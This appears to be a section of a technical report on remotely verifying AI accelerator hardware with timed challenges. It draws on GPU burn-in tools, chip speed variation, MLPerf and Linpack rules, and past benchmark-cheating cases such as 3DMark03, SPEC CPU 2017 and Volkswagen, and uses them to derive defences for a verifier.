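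The results from real hardware are more useful to a verifier. During the first tests of more than 24,000 A100s in about 3,000 nodes, SuperBench marked 10.36% of the nodes as defective. Most of the faults were in the connections, with 6.04% of nodes failing a test of their network adapters and 2.03% failing a test of transfers between the host and the GPU. Only 0.23% failed the GEMM test. At that rate, about 29 nodes in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, with eight GPUs per node, would fail a matrix test for innocent reasons, which is few enough that a verifier could retest them all.

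### SIGMA and AMD's validation tools

Microsoft reused the idea on newer, less reliable hardware. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research report, describes a training system that ran on up to 2,144 accelerators of a recently introduced type. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun, which suggested that some nodes were already faulty when the job started. Each node now gets a quick or comprehensive check before the scheduler can assign it work. The validation stage of returning a faulty node to service fell from an average of 28.75 hours in March 2025 to 4.45 in August. The longest uninterrupted run of a large job rose from 24 hours in March to 80 in July, but Microsoft also automated fault detection and recovery over those months, so the longer runs can't be attributed to the checks alone.

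When a physical server fails, the repair system moves the virtual machine to a healthy server and validates it again under the same node name. The name then refers to different GPUs. A verifier that kept records by node name would have to treat this legitimate change as suspicious or ignore it, so it should keep records by each chip's device key instead.

AMD published a comparable system for its own GPUs in July 2026. Yeruva (2026), in *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap*, describes the Cluster Validation Framework, which works in six phases:

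0. select the nodes that have suitable hardware;
1. test each node's GPUs, memory and links;
2. measure the bandwidth between the GPUs inside a node;
3. check the network cards;
4. measure each network connection between nodes;
5. run a communication test across many nodes.

The three standard hardware tests in phase 1 take five to six minutes each, but the framework skips that phase unless the operator turns it on. A node that fails one phase does not go on to the next.

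The operator also sets the pass thresholds, and some defaults are loose. In phase 2, a healthy node with eight MI300X GPUs reaches about 250 to 300 gigabytes per second, while the default threshold is 100. Yeruva writes that phase 2 catches a single degraded link, which can cut the bandwidth by 15 to 30%. But a 30% cut from 250 leaves 175, so the node would pass at the default setting. The network threshold in phase 4 is far stricter, at 380 gigabits per second on a 400-gigabit card.

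Phase 1 can also use the ROCm Validation Suite, AMD's older collection of stress, power, memory and link tests. For most of these tests, the operator must judge whether the reported measurement is reasonable, but the stress module mentioned earlier sets a target. In the sample output in AMD's *System Validation*, an MI300X passes with 1,687 TFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic against a target of 1,215, so it could have lost more than a quarter of its speed and still passed.

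### How much healthy GPUs differ

Operators have good reason to leave some slack, because GPUs of the same model do not all run at the same speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing centres and found an average variation of 8% and a maximum of 22%, with a few outliers up to 1.5 times slower than the median.

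A newer study, *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers* (Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele, 2026), separates differences between GPUs from changes in one GPU over time. It timed 16-bit matrix multiplication on two American supercomputers over several months. On Perlmutter, which uses A100s, all but 0.066% of measurements were within 2.5% of the same GPU's best time. Differences between GPUs were larger, at about 5% across the system for the 80-gigabyte A100 and 12% for the 40-gigabyte version, excluding outliers. With outliers, they reached 28%.

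Suppose H100s vary in speed as A100s do, and the fastest one completes the chain of twenty matrix products from the previous section in 2.3 seconds. The verifier has to set the time limit high enough for honest owners of slow chips to pass, so the owner of a fast chip has time to spare.

| Variation the limit allows for | Time limit | Share of the fastest chip's speed needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
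| 2.5% (one chip against its own record) | 2.36 s | 98% |
| 5% (80 GB A100s, without outliers) | 2.42 s | 95% |
| 12% (40 GB A100s, without outliers) | 2.58 s | 89% |
| 28% (all A100s, with outliers) | 2.94 s | 78% |

If no honest chip may fail the time limit, the operator can use 22% of its best chip for other work during the test and still pass. An A100 would need at least 4.5 seconds, so even the loosest limit in the table excludes it. A chip 1.5 times slower than normal, like the worst that Sinha and colleagues found, would take about 3.5 seconds and fail. The verifier would probably do better to investigate such chips individually than to relax the limit for every chip.

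The variation causes more trouble when the models are close in speed. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the 80-gigabyte A100 was only about 7% faster on average than the 40-gigabyte version, but the 40-gigabyte cards differed from one another by 12%, so no single time limit could reliably separate the two models.

Memory bandwidth separates them much better. Ujeniya and colleagues found that it varied by less than 0.05% across 160 A100s, and saw the same stability on H100s and H200s. Matrix multiplication performance varied by just under 5% across 304 A100s, even after they excluded the fastest 5% and slowest 5% of runs. They attribute the difference to power. Heavy arithmetic pushes each chip to its power limit, so it has to lower its clock speed by an amount that varies from chip to chip. The bandwidth test stays below the limit, so the clock speed doesn't drop.

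The two A100 versions have bandwidths of about 1.5 and 2 terabytes per second, a gap hundreds of times larger than the variation. A bandwidth test should also distinguish the H200 from the H100, which the matrix challenge cannot do. Adding a memory test to the challenge could therefore make it more precise than the matrix test alone, if the memory test runs long enough that network delays don't matter.

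### Burn-in as attestation

Burn-in gives a verifier a large amount of real load that it would otherwise have to arrange. The dataset of Xiong and colleagues has 2,441 measurements for each node, and a cheap board with a copied key would fail almost all of them.

Multi-node tests might also make it harder to pass the task to an accelerator in another country. If a task made the accelerators at a site exchange data 10,000 times, waiting for a reply each time, moving one of them 500 kilometres away would add 5 milliseconds to each exchange, or 50 seconds in total. Completing the task without that delay would show that the accelerators are close together, though the whole group could still be in the wrong country.

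The existing schedule also has room for a challenge. In the simulation, the Selector spent about 8 hours a month on each node, or 16 minutes a day, so a challenge of a few seconds would add little.

Repeated validation also produces a performance record for each chip. *PAL (2024)*, a study of job scheduling on GPU clusters, reports that slow GPUs stay slow. A verifier could therefore compare each chip with its own past rather than the whole fleet, which would tighten the limit from 28% to 2.5%, as the table shows. At the false-alarm rate of 0.066%, a round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce about 66 false alarms. A retest should clear most of these, except where a chip is still overheating. But 2.5% of a 2.3-second test is only 58 milliseconds, which network delay can easily exceed, so the test would have to last longer. A minute-long chain would give a margin of 1.5 seconds.

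A speed record is too coarse to identify an individual chip. If speeds differ by 12% across a fleet and each chip varies by 2.5%, the verifier can distinguish only about five groups. On Frontier, the second supercomputer that Wei and colleagues tested, the verifier can't distinguish even that many, because most of the AMD MI250X GPUs varied by up to 12% against their own best times, almost as much as the 15% across the whole system.

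As with DCGM, the weaknesses all come from the operator's control. AMD's framework records the outcome of each phase as a text label on the node, which the operator can clear to repeat the test. Being able to clear the label is convenient after a repair, but an outsider can't treat the label as proof of the outcome.

SuperBench's baseline also comes from the operator's hardware, so, like DCGM's comparison between GPUs, it would pass a fleet made up entirely of one slower model. A verifier could still use the method by learning the baseline from GPUs it controls, or from many unrelated operators, and applying it to the suspect fleet.

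Timing is harder to fix. The Selector tests the nodes most likely to break down, while a verifier wants to test nodes at random, including reliable ones. Checks between jobs also run on one node at a time, as each becomes free, whereas a verifier has to challenge a whole site at once. The acceptance test and the check after site-wide maintenance suit this best because the whole cluster is already idle, but they are rare and the operator knows about them well in advance.

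## Standard benchmarks: MLPerf and Linpack

MLPerf is the main family of benchmarks for AI hardware. Companies use their MLPerf scores to sell chips and cloud services, which gives them a reason to cheat that they don't have in their own burn-in tests, where cheating would hurt only themselves. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, has therefore written detailed rules against cheating, and a verifier could borrow some of them. High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the test behind the TOP500 list of supercomputers, has fewer safeguards, but anyone can check its answer with little computation.

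### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training measures how fast a system can train a given model to a target quality, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. For a language model, the target is typically a maximum error in predicting text it was not trained on. Submitters gain nothing by using arithmetic so imprecise that the model learns badly, because it would then need more steps to reach the target.

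The latest round, v6.1, came out on November 16, 2026. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, in 16 minutes on 256 GPUs and in about four minutes on 1,024. The largest runs used 10,240 GPUs. For the previous round, v6.0 in June, Nvidia lists its fastest time on each workload. The last column of the table multiplies that time by the number of GPUs.

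| Workload (v6.0) | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (language model) | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B (language model) | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| FLUX.1 (image generator) | 512 | 17.1 | 146 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language model) | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (language model) | 512 | 7.43 | 63 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 512 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| DLRM-dcnv2 (recommender) | 64 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

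The short times depend on very large systems. At the same efficiency, one eight-GPU node would need about 25 minutes for the fine-tuning task and 18 hours for FLUX.1.

The workloads also change quickly. MLCommons (2026) added two workloads in June. By November, a reinforcement learning task and a newer recommender had replaced Llama 3.1 405B and the old recommender among the seven workloads listed by Nvidia (2026). A verifier who took time limits from published scores would have to keep updating the limits.

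Training times vary from run to run, even on the same machine. Training begins with random values and shuffles the data, so the number of steps needed to reach the target is partly random. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the original design, which required five runs for image tasks and ten for the others, dropped the fastest and slowest, and averaged the rest. Even with this averaging, the goal was only for 90% of a system's results to fall within 5% of one another for image tasks and 10% for the others. A single run is therefore a poor basis for a tight time limit.

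A verifier could measure the quality of a returned model with far less computation than the operator would need to train it. But this would establish only that somebody had trained the model at some point. MLPerf's models and datasets are public, so the operator could have trained it months earlier. To prove that the training happened during the test, the operator would have to supply evidence of the intermediate steps, and the verifier would have to repeat some of them.

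### MLPerf Inference

Inference means running a trained model. MLPerf Inference tests it with LoadGen, a program that every submitter must use to send queries and time the answers. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. LoadGen specifies which samples (images or pieces of text, for example) the system should load from a public dataset. The system loads them into memory and does any permitted preparation before timing starts. When the system signals that it is ready, LoadGen starts sending queries and records when each answer arrives. In a separate accuracy run, the system processes the whole dataset and a script checks the answers.

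The original benchmark had four scenarios:

- In single-stream, LoadGen sends one query, waits for the answer and then sends the next.
- In multistream, it sends a group of samples at fixed intervals.
- In server, queries arrive at random times, as they would on a busy website, and the system must answer nearly all of them within a time limit.
- In offline, LoadGen sends everything at once and measures the total speed.

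A pseudorandom generator picks the samples and, in the server scenario, the arrival times. Every submitter uses the same seed and therefore gets the same sequence.

A reliable measurement takes many queries. To estimate the share of answers that meet the time limit, MLPerf uses the formula for the size of an opinion poll:

*N* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *p* is the share that must arrive in time, *m* is the margin of error and *z* depends on the confidence required. With *p* = 99%, *m* = 0.05% and 99% confidence (*z* ≈ 2.58), *N* is about 263,000. In 2019, some multistream tests took between 2.5 and 7 hours.

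The systems are now much larger. In v6.0, published in April 2026, Nvidia used 288 GPUs for the DeepSeek-R1 workload, the largest inference submission at that time, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. The system produced about 2.49 million tokens (words or parts of words) per second in the offline scenario and 1.56 million in the server scenario. The server rate was 38% lower on identical hardware, so a verifier's time limit would apply to only one scenario. According to Nvidia, the new workloads in that round included text, images, video generation and recommendations. In v6.1, published in September, AMD had the fastest DeepSeek-R1 result, using 512 GPUs, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

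### Rules and compliance tests

MLPerf's first inference rules (2019) ban "benchmark detection", which means recognising the test and behaving differently while it runs. They also ban any use of information about the dataset's content, and the caching of queries, answers or intermediate results. Real services cache common queries, but Reddi and colleagues explain that the benchmark's datasets were small enough for a large system to store completely, which would let it look up answers instead of computing them.

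MLCommons reveals the official seeds late to limit how much submitters can tune for a known sequence. Under the MLPerf submission rules, it releases them on the Friday before the week of the deadline, which gives submitters seven days. That is too short to redesign a product around the sequence, but far too long for an attestation challenge, where the operator should learn the nonce only when timing starts.

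Some compliance tests check directly for violations. The first four in the table come from Reddi and colleagues, and the fifth is part of the audit procedure in Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*.

| Test | Method | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | record a random selection of answers during the timed run and compare them with the accuracy run | a system that gives worse answers when only speed counts |
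| Caching | time one run with no repeated samples and another with repeats | a system that reuses its answers to repeated queries |
| Alternative seeds | replace the official seed and compare speeds | tuning to the official order or timing of queries |
| Custom dataset | replace the public data and compare speed and accuracy | answers or shortcuts stored for the public data |
| Altered model | change the model slightly, which should ruin its accuracy but barely affect its speed | stored results |

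The caching test detects only systems that run faster when inputs repeat. A system with every answer already stored would pass, because it would be equally fast with and without repeats. It would also pass the accuracy test, because the stored answers are correct, and the alternative-seed test, because it can look them up in any order. Only a change to the data or the model would expose it.

MLPerf doesn't require every compliance test for every model. In a version of the submission rules from about 2024, only the image classifier ResNet-50 needed the caching test. Llama 2 70B had a test of its own, and two other generative models had none. Submitters run the tests themselves and upload the logs. If a test points to a problem, they must explain it to the review committee.

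The rules depend partly on submitters acting in good faith. The 2019 document calls it "very naughty" for submitters to pick their best runs, and notes that doing so could improve their scores.

### Review and audit

MLCommons supplements the tests with reviews by other submitters. Submitters must provide enough source code or software details for others to reproduce their results. Each submitter reviews at least one rival's entry and can object to particular lines of code. Rivals have both the expertise and the motive to find tricks. The review committee discusses the objections, and the submitters vote if it can't agree.

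Reddi and colleagues report that in the first inference round, this review found about 40 issues in some 180 results from the closed division, where everyone must use equivalent models. Some results had missed their accuracy or speed requirements, and some submitters had misread the rules. Automatic checks caught many of the issues, and about three engineers handled the rest. MLCommons released 166 of the results.

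In an audit, Jiang says, the auditor logs in to the machine remotely or directs the owner through a shared screen, chooses which benchmarks to repeat, and treats a difference of more than 2% as significant. A session takes at least four hours and can last several days. The auditor also compares the machine's hardware with the submitted description, but gets the accelerator's model name from the machine, with the owner's guidance. This check is usually enough when a well-known company is selling a real product, but a verifier looking for a fake accelerator can't rely on it, because the fake could report whatever name its owner chose.

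A remote challenge has no rival reviewers, no source code that the verifier can match to the running program, and no three-week review period. MLCommons also wouldn't accept the resulting score as verified. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies comparing results to identify any difference in verified status. When Nvidia published early Vera Rubin results on MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark for AI agents, it had to label them as pending verification.

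### MLPerf against the six requirements

MLPerf draws its inputs from a public dataset, and the seed changes only their order and timing, so the inputs are neither fresh nor secret. The complete set of answers may also be very small. For example, 25,000 answers averaging 300 tokens would take up about 15 megabytes at two bytes per token.

The answers depend on most of the computation, since a language model uses all of its layers to produce each token. But an operator could use a smaller model that gives similar answers. MLPerf limits this with accuracy targets, often 99% of the original model's score, and with rules on which model changes are acceptable. Enforcing some of those rules requires reading the code. During the timed run, MLPerf's load generator, LoadGen, normally discards the answers without checking them.

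Checking the results takes little compute as long as the data is public, because the correct labels or reference answers already exist. For new questions, the verifier would have to run the model on its own hardware to get the answers.

In most submissions, LoadGen runs on the system under test, so the operator controls the clock. MLPerf also has a Network division, in which a separate machine runs LoadGen and sends the queries over a network. This division needs the least change of any part of MLPerf to work as a challenge, because a verifier that owned the separate machine would control both the seed and the clock.

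MLPerf's main strength is the load it puts on the hardware. Large language models fill the HBM and use the arithmetic units heavily, and the training workloads also test the links between GPUs. But the score is for a whole system. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) calls the training benchmarks "full system tests" of models, software and hardware. The benchmarks are also open to any kind of chip. Google (2026) published ten v6.1 training results from a mixture of Nvidia GPUs and its own TPU accelerators.

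Software alone can improve performance as much as a new generation of chips. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's optimisations raised its inference performance by up to 1.6 times between v6.0 and v6.1, about five months apart. In the training round, Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the previous generation. The two figures come from different benchmarks, but they suggest that a verifier could easily mistake an honest operator with outdated software for one with outdated chips.

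Setup also requires a lot of disk space. AMD tells anyone reproducing its v6.0 training results to set aside at least 6 terabytes for preparing the FLUX.1 dataset. The models for the Llama 2 70B inference test can take up to 500 gigabytes, according to SCC's *MLPerf rules and validation*, the instructions for a student contest. An operator downloads these files only once but must drain the node for every test.

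### A version with secret inputs

The verifier could keep the public model but send new questions after starting its own clock. Stored answers and tuning to a known seed would then be useless. Recognising the test would also help the operator much less, since the chip would still have to do the work. The verifier could reuse LoadGen for this, because MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference LoadGen python bindings* notes that LoadGen doesn't depend on a particular model or dataset.

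The single-stream scenario could supply the memory test that the matrix challenge lacks. To produce each token, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory, and it normally can't begin the next token until it has produced the last one. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each (70 gigabytes), an H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes per second, needs at least 21 milliseconds per token and 6.3 seconds for a 300-token answer. The same calculation gives 4.4 seconds for an H200, which reads 4.8 terabytes per second, and 10.3 seconds for an 80-gigabyte A100. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory would have to fetch at least 38 gigabytes per token over PCIe. At 64 gigabytes per second, the answer would take about three minutes.

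The parameters come from a long training run, so the operator can't recompute them from a nonce instead of reading them, as it could with a random pattern.

Checking takes much less time than answering. The verifier gives the finished answer to its own copy of the model, which can process all 300 tokens in one pass because it doesn't have to generate them. This takes about 2 × 70 billion × 300 = 4.2 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.07 seconds at 600 TFLOPS if the question is short. One GPU could check an answer from each of 100,000 chips in about two hours. Rounding differences can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely, so the verifier would have to accept either one.

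The test would also have weaknesses. Speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, can more than double the speed. That is enough for an A100 to overtake an H100 that doesn't use it. The verifier could use the nonce to pick randomly among the likely tokens, which would make fewer guesses correct, but it would still have to allow for some speed-up. An operator could also store the parameters at four bits each, which halves the data to read, and the resulting errors might look like ordinary rounding. The test also measures the combined memory of whatever hardware runs it. Three gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each could hold the model between them, and their total bandwidth exceeds that of an H100.

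Secret inputs also don't tie the answer to a particular chip, so the verifier would still need signed answers and simultaneous challenges.

### Linpack

HPL is a common acceptance test for new supercomputers. It generates a matrix *A* of *n* rows and columns and a vector *b*, both pseudorandom, and solves the equations *Ax* = *b* for the *n* unknowns in *x*. It uses the method taught in schools, eliminating one unknown at a time, in a form that suits large machines. This takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations. To check the answer, the program multiplies *A* by *x* and subtracts *b*, which takes only about 2*n*². The difference, called the residual, would be zero in exact arithmetic. Because computers round, HPL accepts the answer if

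‖*Ax* − *b*‖ / (*ε* (‖*A*‖ ‖*x*‖ + ‖*b*‖) *n*) < 16,

where the double bars measure the size of a vector or matrix and *ε* is the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻¹⁶.

With *n* = 90,000 and eight bytes per entry, the matrix fills 64.8 of a single H100's 80 gigabytes. Solving the equations takes 4.86 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 9.7 seconds at 50 TFLOPS, a plausible speed for the H100 in 64-bit arithmetic. Checking the solution takes 1.62 × 10¹⁰ operations, 30,000 times fewer, and the check is deterministic, unlike the randomised one for matrix products. The operator sends back only the 90,000 numbers in *x*, or 720 kilobytes, whereas the matrix product in the DCGM section took up gigabytes. The verifier can regenerate *A* from the seed one row at a time, so it never has to store the whole matrix.

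The test also works for a whole cluster. With 1,024 H100s, the matrix can have 32 times as many rows, or 2.88 million. If performance scaled perfectly, the run would take just over five minutes and the answer would be 23 megabytes. A cluster with 10% of its GPUs missing would take about 11% longer, so the verifier could notice the shortage only if it knew the cluster's normal run time to within less than 11%.

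Standard HPL can't yet serve as an attestation challenge because it uses a fixed seed. Every run of a given size solves the same equations, so a machine could store the 720-kilobyte solution and return it without redoing the computation. Replacing the seed with a nonce and having the verifier time the run would fix this.

Precision is a harder problem. HPL's rules require 64-bit arithmetic, but the residual shows only that the answer is accurate, not how the operator computed it. An operator can do most of the work at lower precision and then correct the errors in a few quick steps. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, explicitly allows this. With 16-bit numbers, the main working matrix shrinks from 64.8 gigabytes to 16.2, and tensor cores process it much faster. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the chip has 65 gigabytes of memory or fast 64-bit arithmetic.

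AI doesn't need fast 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia has cut it back sharply on some AI chips. The 2025 B300 reaches about 1.3 TFLOPS in native 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 19.5 for the 2020 A100. A verifier who required native 64-bit arithmetic would rank the B300 far below the A100.

### Repeated columns in the Linpack matrix

In 2007, a computer manufacturer ran HPL for about twenty hours and got an answer that failed the residual check by an enormous margin. In *The Problem with the Linpack Benchmark 1.0 Matrix Generator* (2008), Jack Dongarra and Julien Langou traced the failure to the input matrix, which had identical columns, so the equations had no unique solution. The hardware and the solver were working properly.

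HPL's generator produced each number by multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the remainder on division by 2³¹. Such a sequence repeats after at most 2³¹ numbers, about 2.1 billion. The manufacturer had chosen *n* = 2,220,032, so the matrix needed nearly 5 trillion. Columns are identical only if they start at the same point in the cycle. Because this *n* equals 2¹³ × 271, filling 2¹⁸ columns advanced the generator by 2¹⁸ × 2¹³ × 271 = 2³¹ × 271 steps, exactly 271 full cycles. Column 262,145 was therefore the same as column 1, and every later column was also a copy of an earlier one. An odd *n* would have avoided the problem. HPL 2.0 uses a generator with a cycle of 2⁶⁴.

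HPL caught the fault because it checks the answer. A test that measured only speed would have recorded a normal result. In attestation, a bad input could cast suspicion on an honest operator, and it could also make the work much easier. Only 12% of that matrix's columns were distinct. If a verifier had used it as the second matrix in a multiplication challenge, an operator who noticed the pattern could have computed 12% of the product's columns and copied the rest.

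Even columns that differ can give the operator a shortcut. If the generator worked modulo the same prime as the exact-arithmetic challenge, each column would equal the first column times one constant plus another constant, and the operator could get the whole product from two matrix-vector multiplications. The verifier should instead expand the nonce with a cryptographic generator, whose output has no known pattern that an operator could use. This adds little computation, because the number of entries grows with *n*² while the work of multiplying them grows with *n*³.

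## When the test is known in advance: precomputation and special-casing

The repeated columns in the Linpack matrix were an accident, but makers of graphics cards, compilers and cars have deliberately exploited known tests. Their cases show which defences a performance challenge needs.

A tested party can exploit a predictable test in three ways. It can store the answers beforehand and return them without doing the work. It can recognise the test and behave differently while it runs, which is called special-casing. It can also take a shortcut, such as lower precision, that gives an acceptable answer with less work than the tester intended. Real cases often combine these methods, but each needs its own remedy.

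### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

3DMark03, by the Finnish company Futuremark, scored graphics cards by drawing game-like scenes, with the camera following the same path in every run. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (May 2003) described eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers, the software that controls its cards, recognised parts of the test. One relied on the loading screen and the others on particular shaders, small programs that calculate the shape and colour of objects on the screen.

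Once the driver recognised a scene, it usually did less work. In one scene, it stopped clearing the previous frame from memory except when the fixed camera would have shown the smears left by old frames. In another, it cut off the sky just outside the camera's view. It also replaced the shader that drew water with a faster one, which produced a similar but not identical picture and more than doubled the early frame rate on some systems.

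Members of Futuremark's testing programme noticed the tricks because their version let them steer the camera off its path. Futuremark then made small changes to the shaders, such as swapping two registers (temporary storage slots), that didn't affect the picture or the amount of work. The driver no longer recognised the test, and the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1% because it divided the difference by the new score. A card from Nvidia's rival ATI lost 1.9%. According to The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03*, ATI acknowledged tuning its drivers for the test and promised to remove the changes.

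Futuremark released the altered test as a patch. But in early June, it withdrew the accusation in a joint statement with Nvidia (The Register, 2003). Futuremark (2003) now called the driver design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". It had no agreed rule for distinguishing optimisations from cheats, and hardware makers provided part of its funding. A verifier should define the permitted optimisations before the first test and should not depend on the operators for money.

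### Intel's compiler and SPEC CPU 2017

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes widely used processor tests. One of the ten programs in the integer part of SPEC CPU 2017 converts XML documents into other formats. In February 2024, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, gave this program special treatment. In a note attached to results including one from 2023, SPEC objects to the use of "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". The special-casing happened before the test began, when the compiler translated the program.

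SPEC did not explain how it found the optimisation or exactly what the compiler changed. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the effect by comparing two 60-core Intel processors with nearly identical cores, the newer one tested with a compiler that lacked the optimisation. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs and clearly slower on the XML one. ServeTheHome put the optimisation's gain in the overall score at a single-digit percentage. Because the overall score is a geometric mean of ten results, a 5% gain from one program would require that program to run about 63% faster (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

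According to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*, SPEC added the note to more than 2,600 results. It left them in its database and refused to publish new results that used the optimisation. On November 17, 2026, SPEC retired the whole suite in favour of SPEC CPU 2026. The new suite's rules ban "benchmark specials", methods tuned narrowly to a SPEC test, and allow SPEC to require new tests.

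### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. The software compared the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure with the test's pattern. It ran the emission controls fully when they matched and weakened the controls on the road. There, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

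Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models.

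The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add driving conditions of its own choosing to the standard test. The European Union introduced road tests in 2017.

### A program's name that changes its speed

Nvidia's assembler, which produces a GPU program's final machine instructions, treats some programs differently because of their names, with no apparent intent to deceive. *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels* (Henry Zhu, December 2025) examines a report that some 8-bit programs ran about 100 TFLOPS faster when their names contained "cutlass", the name of Nvidia's own matrix library. When Zhu compiled the same program under two names, the intermediate code was identical apart from the name, but the assembler arranged the machine instructions differently. One example from the library lost 20% of its speed when Zhu disabled the special treatment. Many other programs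 barely changed, and some became faster.

Zhu's programs still gave correct results, so this is closer to a hidden compiler setting than to the 3DMark03 tricks. But it matters to a verifier, who might set a time limit using one version of a program and send operators another. Even an honest operator's time could then change by several per cent for no visible reason.

### Stored answers

If a challenge always uses the same input, as gpu-burn does, a cheap board needs to store only one 32-byte digest to pass. The table shows what storing the answers to more inputs would require, assuming an H100 needs 2.3 seconds to compute each answer, as it does for the chain of twenty matrix products.

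| Possible inputs | Storage for all digests | Time to compute them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fixed input | 32 bytes | 2.3 seconds |
| 1 million published seeds | 32 megabytes | 27 GPU-days |
| 4.3 billion (32-bit seed) | 137 gigabytes | 313 GPU-years |
| 3.4 × 10³⁸ (128-bit nonce) | 1.1 × 10⁴⁰ bytes | 2.5 × 10³¹ GPU-years |

A 32-bit seed is too short to stop a large operator from precomputing every answer. Ten thousand GPUs could complete the table in less than two weeks, and it would fit on a laptop. With a 128-bit nonce, even a partial table would be almost useless. An operator that stored 10¹⁸ answers, which would take 32 exabytes, would have the right one with a probability of about 3 in 10²¹.

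Asking for randomly chosen rows of the result, as in the exact-arithmetic challenge, doesn't make published seeds safe. Recomputing a few rows takes little compute, so the operator only has to store the hash of each row in advance. The hashes take up about 1 megabyte per seed, so those for a million seeds take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk.

### Why recognition and shortcuts survive a fresh nonce

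A nonce changes the numbers in the task, but the operator can still recognise the task easily because it comes from the verifier and consists of a long chain of matrix products that no customer would want. The operator can then prepare the chip by pausing other jobs or raising its power limit.

How much it matters that an operator can recognise a challenge depends on what the verifier wants to know. Volkswagen's cars had working emission controls, and the laboratory test correctly measured what those controls could do, but regulators wrongly assumed that the cars behaved the same way on the road. If an operator recognises a challenge and answers it with the accelerator in question, the answer still proves that the accelerator is available at that moment. Recognition becomes a serious problem when the verifier wants to infer what happened between tests, such as whether the chip was being used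 for someone else's work.

Lower-precision arithmetic is a shortcut that works on any input, so making the input unpredictable doesn't prevent it. In *GEMM the new Gem*, Ma, Hanindhito and colleagues timed the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an A100. It took 7.22 milliseconds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 0.81 in the reduced-precision format TF32, and 0.49 in 16-bit arithmetic. TF32 keeps about three significant decimal digits, compared with seven for 32-bit numbers. A verifier that asked for 32-bit arithmetic but allowed errors of 1% would therefore accept a TF32 answer computed in about a ninth of the time. A much tighter tolerance would catch this, and exact integer arithmetic would remove the need for a tolerance.

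Some shortcuts are just better programming. SPEC's first suite, in 1989, included a matrix multiplication called matrix300. Ma and colleagues say SPEC soon dropped it because its speed depended heavily on the compiler. They think matrix multiplication is now too important to leave out, and suggest testing it with several libraries, sizes and number formats. A verifier would have to revise its time limit whenever someone found a faster method.

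### Why the test data must look random

A GPU can multiply matrices faster when their contents are predictable, even though it performs the same sequence of operations for all matrices of a given size. *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (He, 2024) reports that an A100 reached 295 TFLOPS on matrices of zeros and 257 on random numbers, a difference of 15%.

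The difference comes from power use. A transistor uses a little energy each time it switches between 0 and 1, and regular data cause fewer switches. Random data therefore push the chip to its power limit, where its clock speed drops. He tested this by capping the clock speed. When the cap was low enough that neither kind of data reached the power limit, the difference disappeared.

Other measurements fit this account. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when only the matrix values changed. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, found power differences of almost 40% with no change in running time. They had chosen matrices small enough to keep the chip from having to slow down.

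The effect can be larger on newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that filling one of the two matrices with zeros cut the multiplication time by 21% on a B300, and by 39% when the program grouped eight multiplications together. The engineers noticed this while comparing two communication systems, one of which seemed faster only because its test used uninitialised memory instead of realistic values. The percentages come from a single run that did not record power or clock speed, so the cause is unconfirmed.

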